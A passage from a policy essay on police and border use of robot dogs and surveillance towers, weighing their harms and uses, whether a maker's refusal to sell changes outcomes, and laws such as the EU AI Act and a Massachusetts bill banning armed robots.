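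Spot is a poor tool for cheap surveillance because it is expensive, runs for only a short time and needs an operator in police work. Its advantage is that it can carry a camera up a stairwell or through a bedroom door. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal camera, and both Spots that New York's police bought in 2023 have thermal cameras. The department's current policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), states that officers don't ask a court before using a robot because they use robots only in emergencies. American courts let police enter a home without a warrant in an emergency, so this reasoning is sound unless officers begin using the robots for ordinary searches.

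The same policy bans recording anything the robots' cameras, microphones and sensors pick up, which removes much of the worry about surveillance if officers follow it. Seattle shows what can happen when police do keep footage. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) describes two reports on the city's police camera centre, which had streamed traffic cameras without authorisation. Federal agencies also had access to data from those cameras. A month later, auditors from New York University's law school urged Seattle's police to get a warrant before using the network to trace someone's past movements, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). They also found that the system failed to log some AI searches. Where a robot's video goes matters more than the quality of its camera, and a robotics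 company can ask buyers about this.

### Public housing and a tent camp

New York's police leased their first Spot, named Digidog, in late 2020 under a contract worth about $94,000. On 12 April 2021 they brought it to a domestic incident in a public housing building in Manhattan. The robot stayed on standby while officers handled the call, but Police Magazine's *NYPD Criticized Over Use of Robot Dog* (2021) reports that Brad Hoylman, the local state senator, thought using it there was especially harmful because residents might already mistrust the police. The department ended the contract ten days after the incident. John Miller, a senior police official, complained that critics had found language "to somehow make this evil", according to Fortune (2021), while the mayor's spokesperson was glad that the Digidog had been "put down".

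The robot did nothing that day, so the objection must have been to its presence. Residents saw a machine that most people knew from videos arrive at their building, and some of them took it as a sign of how the police regarded them. Miller could fairly reply that domestic calls are dangerous for officers wherever they happen. But police can defend using a robot in a poor neighbourhood much more easily if they have already used it in a rich one.

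Honolulu's police made this problem worse by buying a Spot to use with homeless people in particular. In 2021 they spent $150,045 of federal pandemic money on the robot and used it at a city-run tent camp, where it took residents' temperatures and carried a tablet for interviews and medical appointments. Darren Chun, an assistant police chief, told Civil Beat (2025) that the robot protected residents and staff, who otherwise had to be tested and quarantined after each exposure to the virus. Lieutenant Mike Lambert estimated that it would save between $117,000 and $242,760 in 90 days. Even at the lower rate, the savings would have covered the robot's price in about four months.

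Lambert's estimate assumes that an officer would otherwise have stood next to each resident with a thermometer. Residents could have taken their own temperatures, and the robot was not always available. Vice's *Police Outsourcing Human Interaction With Homeless People to Boston Dynamics' Robot Dog* reports that, according to police logs for autumn 2021, the robot lost its signal on some days and was kept inside on others because of the weather.

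Jongwook Kim, legal director of the Hawaii branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, called this use of robots dehumanising. "Because these people are houseless, it's considered OK to do that," he said in News Tribune's *Robotic police dogs*. His objection is reasonable, since it seems unlikely that the city would send a robot dog to take temperatures in a Waikiki hotel. Residents who disliked the robot also had little freedom to refuse it, because the camp offered them a legal place to sleep. The US Treasury reviewed the robot's purchase and found it legally permissible, but didn't have to consider whether the police were treating people equally.

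Unequal use is hard to prove without records. In 2024 New York's police inspector recommended that the department track how it uses surveillance technology and report the effects on protected groups, such as racial minorities. The police rejected both ideas because the law did not explicitly require them, according to citymeetings.nyc (2025). The department's 2026 policy does require a log of each robot's date, place and purpose. A manufacturer or city council could use that log to check which neighbourhoods the robots go to.

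### Fear and affection

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks people are right to feel uneasy about police robots. He told Kelly that overusing them "will further dehumanize police to the public" and break ties that took years to build. A resident can argue with an officer, explain herself or ask for help, but when she meets a legged robot with a camera, she may not know who is watching or whether anyone is.

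Beryl Lipton of the EFF has nearly the opposite worry. She told Kelly that calling the machine a dog makes people fond of it, and that this makes a growing stock of police equipment seem friendly. Both worries can be right, because meeting Spot at a police open day, where children want to pet it, is different from meeting it on a stairwell during a raid. Lipton's worry is more uncomfortable for a company, since Boston Dynamics relied heavily on dancing videos to make Spot famous.

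Distance can also help the person police are confronting. The robots carry speakers and microphones, so an officer can talk to a frightened man for an hour without either endangering the other. Calo accepts this, though he does not think "every police officer needs a robot partner".

### Emergencies

Police make their best case for using robots with emergencies like the one in Hyannis on 6 March 2024. Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024) reports that a man fired a rifle at officers and barricaded himself in a house. Trooper John Ragosa searched the two upper floors with a Spot robot named Roscoe, then steered it into the basement, where the man came out of a bedroom with his rifle and knocked it over. Ragosa got the robot back on its feet and followed the man up the stairs with it. The man knocked it down again and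 shot it three times. He also fired at a tracked robot outside but missed. Police put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered soon afterwards.

The robot found an armed man and drew three shots that he might otherwise have fired at an officer or a police dog. It probably protected him too, because an officer who met him in that basement would have had good legal grounds to shoot. Kelly describes Ragosa's job that day as hostage rescue, but the robot did not free a hostage. Police had already got the man's mother and other relatives out, according to The Washington Times (2024).

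Police robots could save more suspects than officers. American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, while suspects kill roughly 60 officers. Many police shootings happen within seconds on a street, where no robot could help. But in a siege, police have time to send for a robot, which lets them keep track of the suspect while they wait.

There is less evidence from New York. During a home invasion in the Bronx in 2021, the robot's camera showed that the suspects had already fled, so no officer had to go in to find out. On 18 April 2023, a week after Mayor Eric Adams announced that the city had bought two new Spots, a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan and the fire department sent a robot dog inside. Adams said that the robot had kept firefighters out of danger, according to Amsterdam News (2023). Protecting firefighters is a good reason to own a robot, but his statement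 is not evidence that the robot found anyone trapped.

The police had used Digidogs only five times by May 2024, including at the garage and three times in 2021, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). The 2023 purchase, with accessories, cost about $750,000. Pusic and Garon (2024) argue in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* that the price alone is a strong reason for cities to buy few of these robots, because bomb scares and hostage situations are extremely rare.

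The cost argument is weaker than it looks. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. By that standard, a $360,000 robot is worth its price if it has about a 3 percent chance of saving a life before it wears out. A busy regional bomb squad's robot could plausibly reach that, but a small-town police department's probably couldn't.

### From emergencies to patrol

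A robot that a city buys for emergencies will sit unused most of the time. Seattle had 53 reports of explosions and bomb threats through October 2026, down from 73 a year earlier, according to Focal News' *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026). The bomb squad responded to two critical bomb threats, and neither involved an explosive. The police did not explain why they need a second Spot robot. Critics expect departments with idle robots to find other uses for them, such as patrolling.

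Some of the pressure to use the robot comes from people who dislike waste. Camron Hurt, who runs the accountability group Common Cause Hawaii, criticised Honolulu for spending money on a robot instead of on people, and asked Civil Beat why the police weren't using it to patrol parks at night. Kim wants the department to get rid of it because he expects that officers who look for a use will eventually find one that violates people's rights.

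So far the feared extension has not happened in Honolulu. Lambert told the city council in 2021 that the ideas for future uses "would be endless", but the robot has not worked since that year. It went to the major events division and then, in May 2024, to the IT department, whose programmers were still considering searches and surveillance as possible tasks in 2025. New York's policy now forbids using Spot for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control. For patrol, the city tried a different robot, the wheeled Knightscope K5 security robot, which Adams announced on the same day as the two Spots. The police retired it in February 2024.

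Robots were on patrol from the start of the 2026 football World Cup, held from 11 June to 19 July. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, supplied four Spot robots for the broadcast centre in Dallas and the New York–New Jersey stadium. Their duties included autonomous patrols (Carscoops, 2026). Outside the Dallas centre, a live police dog sniffed cars before they parked (Axios, 2026).

People claimed in social media videos that the robot dogs at the World Cup were scanning faces. eWeek's *World Cup ‘Robot Dogs’ Put Stadium Security Tech on Display* reports that FIFA, football's governing body, and Boston Dynamics both denied this and said the robots passed anything suspicious to human guards. The denial appears to be true of the robots themselves, but anyone who records their video can run face recognition on it later. A firm that wants to reassure people therefore also has to talk about how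 the video is stored.

Héctor García, the mayor of Guadalupe, a Mexican city next to Monterrey, bought four robot dogs after two officers were murdered on patrol in 2025, and asked how a machine could enter a dangerous scene before an officer did. heise's *FIFA World Cup 2026* identifies them as small Unitree Go2 robots and reports that the mayor wanted them to respond first to brawls and drunk people. They have cameras, night vision and loudspeakers, but no weapons. At an earlier match they patrolled entrances and monitored crowds, according to Gulf News' *Advanced robots are supporting safety operations at FIFA World Cup venues*. These accounts date from before or during the tournament, so they are better evidence of plans than of results.

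The four robots cost 2.5 million pesos in total, or about $36,000 each, roughly a third of the starting price of a Spot. High prices have probably done more than written policies to limit police use of robot dogs to bomb squads, and prices are falling.

### Towers and deaths in the desert

The most serious charge against unarmed machines at the border is that they contribute to people's deaths. The argument starts with a US Border Patrol policy, adopted in the mid-1990s, of blocking the easy crossings near cities. This pushed migrants into more dangerous country, especially in Arizona, which researchers call the funnel effect. They estimate that at least 10,000 people died crossing the border over the next 25 years, and The Intercept (2023) reports that most of them think the true figure is considerably higher.

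Surveillance towers may make people walk even further, because smugglers know roughly where the towers are and choose routes to avoid them. A tower in the Arizona desert can see up to 7.5 miles (12 km), according to The Star's *Surveillance tech makes US-Mexico border even deadlier* (2022). On flat ground, someone walking straight through the area it covers would travel 15 miles, and someone going round the edge would travel almost 24. Hills make the real area irregular, but avoiding it still adds miles, which people walk in great heat with whatever water they can carry.

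Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, examined whether increased surveillance had shifted migrants' routes towards more remote and difficult terrain in one busy corridor between Arizona and the Mexican state of Sonora. Using terrain maps and data on human activity, they found a significant correlation between the locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and the places where human remains were later found. In a companion paper on Arizona's Altar Valley, three of the same researchers reported that after an earlier set of towers went up, the locations of remains shifted towards areas that were outside the towers' view and more exhausting to cross.

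The correlation between surveillance towers and migrant deaths is weaker evidence of harm than headlines about "deadlier" technology suggest. Border agencies put towers where people cross, so towers and deaths would appear near each other even if the towers had no effect. Searchers find only some of the dead, sometimes years later. Other things also changed in those years. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* shows that deaths in southern Arizona rose substantially after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, which led to walls in the same region. A study by Contreras-Velasco of 23 Mexican cities, described by UC Davis, suggests that violence between cartels can also divert migrants. The Verge Today cites Title 42, a pandemic rule that let agents expel people without a hearing, as a possible cause of the very high toll in 2022.

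The before-and-after comparison in the Altar Valley addresses the first of these doubts better than the others. Towers probably make crossing more dangerous nearby, but nobody has shown how many deaths they cause, and the walls and the original policy may well have caused more deaths.

Supporters of the towers can argue that cameras could save people by spotting them in trouble, but this works only if someone comes to help. Javier Mendoza, 45, died of exposure in Nogales, Arizona, about 500 feet from the border wall and within view of three towers, according to Tribuno del Pueblo. People found his body on 8 March 2021. José Morales Bernal died near three towers in New Mexico three years later.

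### Rescue, inspection, detection and pursuit

Companies that sell to border agencies like to talk about rescue, and the agencies welcome this. But rescue is only one of four jobs that the same robot can do.

| Job | What the robot does | What happens to a person it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Looks for someone in danger | A medic or an agent brings help, though the person may later face deportation |
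| Inspection | Checks a place, such as a tunnel, for gas or collapse | Usually there is nobody there |
| Detection | Reports anyone who enters an area | Agents decide whether to go, and may not |
| Pursuit | Keeps a particular person in view until agents arrive | Agents arrest the person, or the person runs into rougher ground |

Inspection raises the fewest objections, and ICE has described tunnel inspection as the job of its Spot robots. But a robot that checks a tunnel for gas can also find people hiding there.

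Detection is not wrong in itself. Elected legislatures pass immigration laws, and a state that means to enforce them has to know who is crossing. Finding people near the fence may also be safer for them than finding them after they have walked for three days. The argument depends on what the agency does next, so a company can ask whether the software flags a person who has stopped moving, who receives that alert at night, and how quickly someone has to go out. An agency that cannot answer these questions is buying only a detection system, however it is marketed.

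Pursuit is the hardest use to defend on humanitarian grounds. The drones that Border Patrol is considering would follow people until agents reached them, and a person who hears a drone overhead may run, drop their water or leave a slower companion behind. The agency can fairly reply that losing sight of someone in the desert in July is also dangerous, but that argument is weak if the drone is following a family through a town.

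### What local ordinances and the EU AI Act cover

The ACLU has campaigned since 2016 for city laws that make police disclose surveillance technology and give elected councils a say over it. By May 2024, 23 places with 17.7 million people, about one American in twenty, had passed such a law, according to Pusic and Garon. The EFF also wants disclosure and a role for local councils.

These laws vary in strength. New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy 90 days before they use a new technology and to consider public comments on it, but the police commissioner can proceed despite objections. Seattle's 2017 ordinance is stronger because it requires a review of new surveillance technology and city council approval of the policies that govern its use.

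New York and Seattle both placed police robot dogs under existing policies. New York's police covered Digidog under their policy on "situational awareness cameras". The city's Department of Investigation objected that the robots needed their own policy because, unlike cameras, they can open doors, scan rooms in three dimensions and detect gas. It also found that the ban on weapons appeared only in an internal guide, not in the published rules. Officers had used a robot inside a home in July 2023, although the manufacturer's instructions advised against home environments. The police did not write a separate robot policy until February 2026, five years after the first deployments and after the city had amended the law. Seattle finished its review three days after the council voted for the funding, and concluded that a 2023 policy already covered Spot.

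Councils have limited control over the purchase itself because the money often comes from elsewhere. New York used assets that police had seized, and Honolulu used pandemic relief. Seattle used a federal grant, which the council passed as part of a larger package without discussing the robot. In Los Angeles, a police charity offered a $278,000 Spot as a gift, and the council accepted it by 8 votes to 4 in May 2023 on condition that the police report on its use every quarter. San Diego's council voted unanimously in July 2026 to accept a robotic tactical vehicle from a SWAT association, according to Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026). Councils do sometimes refuse. In Minneapolis, a tied vote the same month stopped an expansion of police drones.

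City ordinances bind city departments, but not ICE, Border Patrol or state police forces such as the one that owned Roscoe. Local surveillance law is therefore almost irrelevant to a company selling to border agencies.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates what software does and has few rules about the machine that carries it. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use. The act also bans software that predicts, from profiling alone, whether a person will commit a crime.

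Many other police and border uses count as high-risk, including face recognition on recorded video and systems that detect or identify people for border control. Makers of these systems will have to test and document them and allow for human oversight, but those duties do not apply yet. Police and border agencies will register such systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, and a government may be tempted to claim this exemption for its border towers.

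Italy's national police already use Spot. When an officer steers the robot up to an abandoned suitcase and looks through its camera, the AI Act adds almost nothing to ordinary police and data-protection law. If the police loaded software onto the same robot to detect people crossing a border at night, the system would be high-risk under the Act.

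## Whether a company's refusal changes anything

If Boston Dynamics refuses to sell a police department a robot dog, the department can buy one from Ghost Robotics, an American firm that sells them mainly to armed forces, or a much cheaper Chinese model through a reseller. "If we don't, somebody else will" is probably the most common argument for taking a military or police order. It is often true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants the money.

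### The replaceability sum

Replaceability is the degree to which another supplier would fill an order that a company refuses. Let *H* be the net harm of supplying the customer, meaning the harm minus any good the robots do. Let *s* be the probability that a rival supplies the customer instead, and *R* the net harm if it does. Refusing then averts

*H* − *s* × *R*

Suppose the company's robots would do 10 units of harm (*H* = 10), the chance that a rival replaces it is 90 percent (*s* = 0.9), and the rival's robots would do just as much harm (*R* = 10). Refusing averts 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 unit, so the company gives up the whole contract to prevent a tenth of the harm. Now suppose the rival is more careless about training and repairs, so that *R* is 12. Refusing averts 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8 units, so it makes things slightly worse. With those harms, refusing helps only if the chance of replacement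 is below 10/12, or about 83 percent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones to within 20 percent. A 20 percent difference in *R* was enough to turn a small gain into a small loss, so the calculation is not much use for close calls. It is better for showing a company that it should find out who else could supply the customer, how soon, and how they would behave. It also works for good uses. If a bomb squad's robot would do 10 units of good, *H* is −10. If a rival's robot would do 8 units of good and *s* is still 0.9, refusing averts −10 + 7.2 = −2.8 units of harm, which means the public loses 2.8 units of good.

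The people who judge whether a refusal would change anything usually work for the company that wants the contract, and they find it easy to imagine a worse rival taking the work instead.

### What the sum leaves out

A rival rarely delivers the same robot on the same day. If the customer would have used the robots for five years and the rival needs a year to catch up, *R* falls from 10 to 8, and refusing averts 2.8 instead of 1. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced Taser-armed drones as an answer to school shootings, then paused the project after a national backlash. It took about four years for another company to fill the gap. According to EFF, Campus Guardian Angel has planned school pilots in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones that crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. Whether the delay did any good depends on whether the drones would have saved children,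 and EFF points out that the demonstrations mostly involve stationary mannequins.

The value of *s* also depends on what other companies decide. If five rivals each have a 37 percent chance of taking an order, *s* is about 0.9. If two of the five refuse as well, *s* drops to 0.75 and the first company's refusal averts 2.5. If all five refuse, it averts the full 10. All six companies can therefore end up selling because each correctly expects the others to. A public refusal can break this pattern if rivals copy it, but it can also leave a profitable opening that draws in a new company, which gets better at the work with each order it wins.

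### Taking part in a wrong

Some people think comparing the outcomes of accepting and refusing is the wrong way to decide. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, an unemployed chemist with a family. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only outcomes matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

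The American philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in a wrong share responsibility for it, even if it would have happened without them. His main example was the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which no single crew made a noticeable difference. Courts have taken a similar view of suppliers. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz. The court had to decide whether the SS had killed people with the gas, whether the firm had supplied it and whether Tesch knew what it was for, but not whether another firm would have filled the orders.

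The usual objection is that refusing gives the company a clearer conscience while other people suffer more, which is true if *R* really is 12. I think the objection has force when the company is confident about the numbers, but it seldom is.

The complicity argument also applies only if the customer is doing wrong, and it weakens as the company's connection to the wrongdoing becomes less direct. It is a strong reason not to design a gun mount for a use the company believes is wrong, but a much weaker reason not to sell an inspection robot to a border agency that will use it for many things, some of them good.

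### Staying in to shape the use

Companies that sell to police and armies often reply that they can do more good as a supplier than as a critic. Suppose a company sells with conditions that cut the harm from 10 to 7 when the buyer keeps to them. If the company refuses instead, and the chance *s* that an equally harmful rival makes the sale is 0.9, the expected harm is 9. Selling with conditions therefore causes less expected harm than refusing if the buyer keeps to them more than a third of the time.

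A buyer who can easily replace a supplier can ignore its conditions or press it to drop them. The ease of replacement that makes refusing look pointless also weakens the supplier's bargaining position. A company has the most influence when it offers something its rivals can't match, which is when its refusal would matter most.

Suppliers can also change their minds about limits. Skydio, a large supplier of drones to American police, had led people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong", including this, and called such bans "ultimately misguided". He argued that people in a Silicon Valley office are badly placed to decide what customers should do, not that somebody else would arm the drones anyway. EFF took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict its customers at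 all, but Bry was talking about the military.

### Ghost Robotics

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* was the first report of the pledge and printed the full letter. An army that wanted an armed robot dog could already get one from a company that had not signed.

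Avik De and Gavin Kenneally founded Ghost after building legged robots as doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania, partly with money from the US Air Force, Navy and Army. Jiren Parikh, who joined them in 2015 and became chief executive, didn't want to compete with Boston Dynamics. "We're going to get our lunch eaten," he recalled thinking, according to Digital Trends. He suggested the military market instead. Boston Dynamics therefore influenced its rival's choice through its strength in legged robots, not through a refusal, since the letter came seven years later.

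In October 2021 a Ghost quadruped appeared with a rifle on its back. Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* describes how SWORD International, a gun company in Nevada, built the weapon, and The War Zone reported that its product card listed a range of 1,200 metres for precise fire. Parikh told TechCrunch that Ghost was "not going to dictate" to government customers how they used its robots, though he limited sales to the United States and allied governments. Ghost has since pointed to government rules as the right place for limits, and its *Robots in the Real World* names the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the State Department's controls on foreign sales.

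An earlier version of Ghost Robotics' website listed more than 450 robots shipped. A later one, *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential*, lists more than 1,000, about half the number of Spots in use. Both versions list more than 25 national-security customers, so the growth may come largely from existing customers buying more.

Those customers have mostly asked in public for things other than guns. The US Army was still only "exploring" a rifle for Ghost's Vision 60 when Roaten (2023) reported on the programme, almost two years after the first such rifle appeared. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force gave Ghost feedback on a robotic arm for opening doors and dealing with explosives, and some undisclosed customers have bought it. Janes also reported that the US military had no formal requirement for robots of this kind, and it usually needs one before a large purchase.

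This is good evidence that *s* was close to 1 for an American army that wanted an armed robot dog in 2022. It is weaker evidence that refusing was pointless, because very few armies have wanted armed robot dogs enough to buy them in large numbers. The armed ground robots in Ukraine mostly run on wheels or tracks, and none of the six signatories was likely to supply those.

### What the signatories did

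Four of the signatories probably gave up very little by making the promise. Agility makes Digit, a humanoid for warehouses, ANYbotics makes a quadruped that inspects industrial plants, and Clearpath is best known for wheeled research robots. Their main customers don't want armed robots. The fourth, Open Robotics, maintained the Robot Operating System, free software that researchers and companies use in all kinds of robots. Its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, so weapons makers can still use it.

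Boston Dynamics gave up more, since police and armies already buy Spot. According to the ACLU of Florida, the company forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. But its promise does not bind its owner, Hyundai. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* noted at the time that another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a walking robot with unmanned weapon systems for counter-terrorism. Hyundai Rotem had also described another military robot, with legs and wheels, as "based on Spot".

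The pledge didn't make Ghost an outcast either. Boston Dynamics sued Ghost over patents in November 2022, and the two companies later settled. In announcing the settlement, Boston Dynamics said both companies wanted, among other things, a national robotics strategy and firm government commitments to use robots. If the signatories hoped to shame rivals into following them, they had not succeeded with Ghost, the most obvious one.

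Refusal has probably mattered more with police than with armies. Police departments buy one or two robots at a time, mostly off the shelf, and dozens have chosen Spot, whose maker won't let them arm it. EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' own ethical commitments than on laws. EFF meant this as a complaint, but if it is right, some companies' refusals are preventing things the law would allow. Refusals can't stop police from improvising, as the Dallas police did without help from their robot's maker.

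### Unitree

Unitree's case is harder to judge. On 15 August 2022, two months before the letter, a quadruped with an anti-tank rocket launcher appeared at Army-2022, an arms fair near Moscow. Much of the coverage goes back to a video from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that a little-known Russian company, Machine Intellect, presented the robot as its own M-81 system and said it could carry and fire weapons. The M-81 was more a display piece than a weapon. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* identified the robot under the black cover as a Chinese home model that ran for no more than a couple of hours and was easy to hack. The War Zone's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) found the same type online for a few thousand dollars.

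The robot looked very much like Unitree's Go1. Chen Li, a co-founder of Unitree, told the South China Morning Post that the company was not aware of such uses, that all its products were for civilians and that it did not support military applications. Unitree could not trace where the Russian robot had come from, and blamed resellers. It then signed the letter. At that point, according to Smith (2022) in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs*, the company's only apparent safeguard against arming its robots was a warning that its warranty did not cover damage from unauthorised modification.

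The promise did not keep robots like Unitree's away from soldiers. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed troops on a joint exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog, which observers thought was a Unitree model. The footage does not prove that Unitree sold the robot to the army or fitted the rifle. A company that sells robots for a few thousand dollars through resellers can refuse an army's order and still end up supplying the army through one of them, in which case the reseller is the rival that fills the order in the sum.

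The US government has not treated Unitree as a civilian firm. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it to a list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. The list now has 188 names, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026). The listed firms lost access to direct US defence contracts at the end of June (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026).

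A broader restriction followed on 28 July, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) acted against foreign-made robots. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes a ban on imports of new humanoids. Ma's *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026) describes a wider ban, covering new models of "advanced" robots built outside the United States. Just before its stock-market listing, Unitree warned investors that its future models might not reach American buyers. Its main existing products remain authorised for sale.

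The FCC's rule depends on where a company builds a robot, so a foreign company gains nothing under it by promising not to arm its products. But the rule may make American refusals more effective. As older Chinese models go out of date, an American police department will have fewer other suppliers if Boston Dynamics refuses to sell to it, and *s* will fall.

### Why the signatories asked for laws

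The signatories wrote in their letter that their own commitment was not enough, and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. A promise binds only the companies that make it, so customers they refuse can buy from someone else. A law also applies to rivals, resellers and individuals who arm robots themselves, and it keeps careful companies from losing business to less careful competitors.

The companies also had their own market to protect. Kelly Peterson, a lawyer at Boston Dynamics, told Massachusetts legislators in July 2025 that "the last thing we want, or that the industry needs" is for consumers to arm these devices. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Peterson mentioned videos of people mounting machine guns on robot dogs and a business that sold robots with flamethrowers. Robert Playter, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics in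 2022, told Axios that the public needs to be able to trust robots before society will accept them broadly. A factory manager who has seen a video of a robot dog firing a gun may hesitate to put one among the workers.

### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics is based, has come closest to passing the kind of law the signatories wanted. Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed the bill in 2023. The ACLU of Massachusetts and the industry both backed it, an unusual alliance because ACLU branches have been among the main critics of police robots.

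The current version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would criminalize making, modifying, selling, possessing or operating a robot that carries a weapon. "Weapon" covers irritants and explosives as well as guns, and a first conviction would mean at least 18 months in custody. The bill would also forbid using a robot, armed or not, to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain anyone, and would let victims sue.

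The bill's large exemptions would cover the Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard, and defence contractors working under Pentagon contracts. Ghost could therefore put a rifle on a robot in Boston for the US Army. This fits the 2022 letter, whose signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. The Department of Homeland Security would not be exempt, so a Massachusetts company that built an armed robot for ICE would break the law unless the state's attorney general gave it a waiver, though a state can rarely prosecute federal agents for doing their jobs.

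Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, and to destroy property when somebody's life is in imminent danger. That seems to rule out a repeat of the Dallas killing, although a defence lawyer might argue that police there were destroying property, because they set off their charge at a wall. The rule against restraining people also applies to officers, so a court might have to decide whether steering an unarmed Spot into a doorway to trap a suspect was restraint. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter, and would have to report each use of an armed robot every quarter. The warrant and reporting rules would not cover robots that carry only cameras, which are most police robots.

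Legislators have come close to passing the ban twice. In July 2024 the state senate added it to a large economic development bill, as Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences* records. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed it from the final deal, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026). Hoodline, a local news site, uses AI to help write its stories, so it is not a strong source, but the sponsors did have to file the bill again in 2025. On 20 May 2026 the House passed it by 155 votes to 1. Michael Day, who chairs the House's judiciary committee, told members that "we in Massachusetts don't wait for tragedy to occur", according to Young's *Mass. House approves 'weaponized' drone bill*.

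The bill then went to the Senate's budget committee, where the Massachusetts Legislature still listed it on 16 July, two weeks before the end of formal sessions. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, suggested that it could pass alone or inside another economic development bill. New rules let legislators meet formally after July, but only to take up bills that negotiators from both chambers are already working on (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026), so a bill waiting in a Senate committee doesn't qualify by itself.

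Other states have found it harder to restrict police than civilians. California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it would have limited how police could use force with robots. New York legislators proposed a ban that applied to civilians. A Montana bill would also have covered local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

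Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF on 30 November, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protected Americans from police with armed drones and robots. So the Massachusetts bill had probably not become law by then, four years after the companies asked for a law.

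## Money, staff, owners and the public: what serving or refusing costs

The six companies that promised in 2022 not to arm their robots gave up some orders. Refusing affects more than sales, because a military customer can also attract investors, drive away engineers and bring the company's drawings under arms-export law. Some of these effects last much longer than the contract.

### What a government customer brings

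The profit from a single order is usually modest. Police orders are small, and Pentagon research contracts often limit profit. When the government covers a contractor's costs and pays a fixed fee on top, American law caps the fee on research work at 15 percent of the estimated cost, so a $3 million project earns the company at most $450,000. If two engineers quit over the project and each costs $200,000 to replace, which is a guess but not an extreme one, the company loses almost all of that profit.

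Companies take these contracts mainly for the larger orders that may follow. The Pentagon signs many prototype deals as "other transactions", which are exempt from much of normal procurement law. If a company won its prototype deal in a competition and the prototype works, the Pentagon can give it the production contract without a second competition. A company that turns down the prototype deal may therefore never get a chance at the larger order. Larger orders also look more likely than they did a few years ago. The Pentagon is starting to use ground robots more widely, according to *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026), although many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

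Soldiers also find faults that factory customers never would. Since July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, has invited foreign firms to send equipment to the front. Each firm trains Ukrainian operators online, and they use the machine and report back. These reports could be worth more than the sale to a maker of legged robots, which still struggle with vegetation and soft ground. A company that refuses military work can learn much of the same from mines and forestry firms, which also work on muddy ground, but lessons about jamming and enemy fire are hard to get outside the military.

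Anduril, an American maker of military drones and border towers, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Makers of robot dogs have attracted smaller sums. In 2024 the South Korean missile maker LIG Nex1 bought 60 percent of Ghost Robotics for $240 million, which values the whole company at $400 million. Hyundai's 2021 purchase of Boston Dynamics valued it at $1.1 billion. The comparison is rough, because Boston Dynamics also had a humanoid and a warehouse robot, but it suggests that a legged-robot company can refuse to arm its machines and still be worth a lot to a buyer.

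### Export rules, clearances and investors

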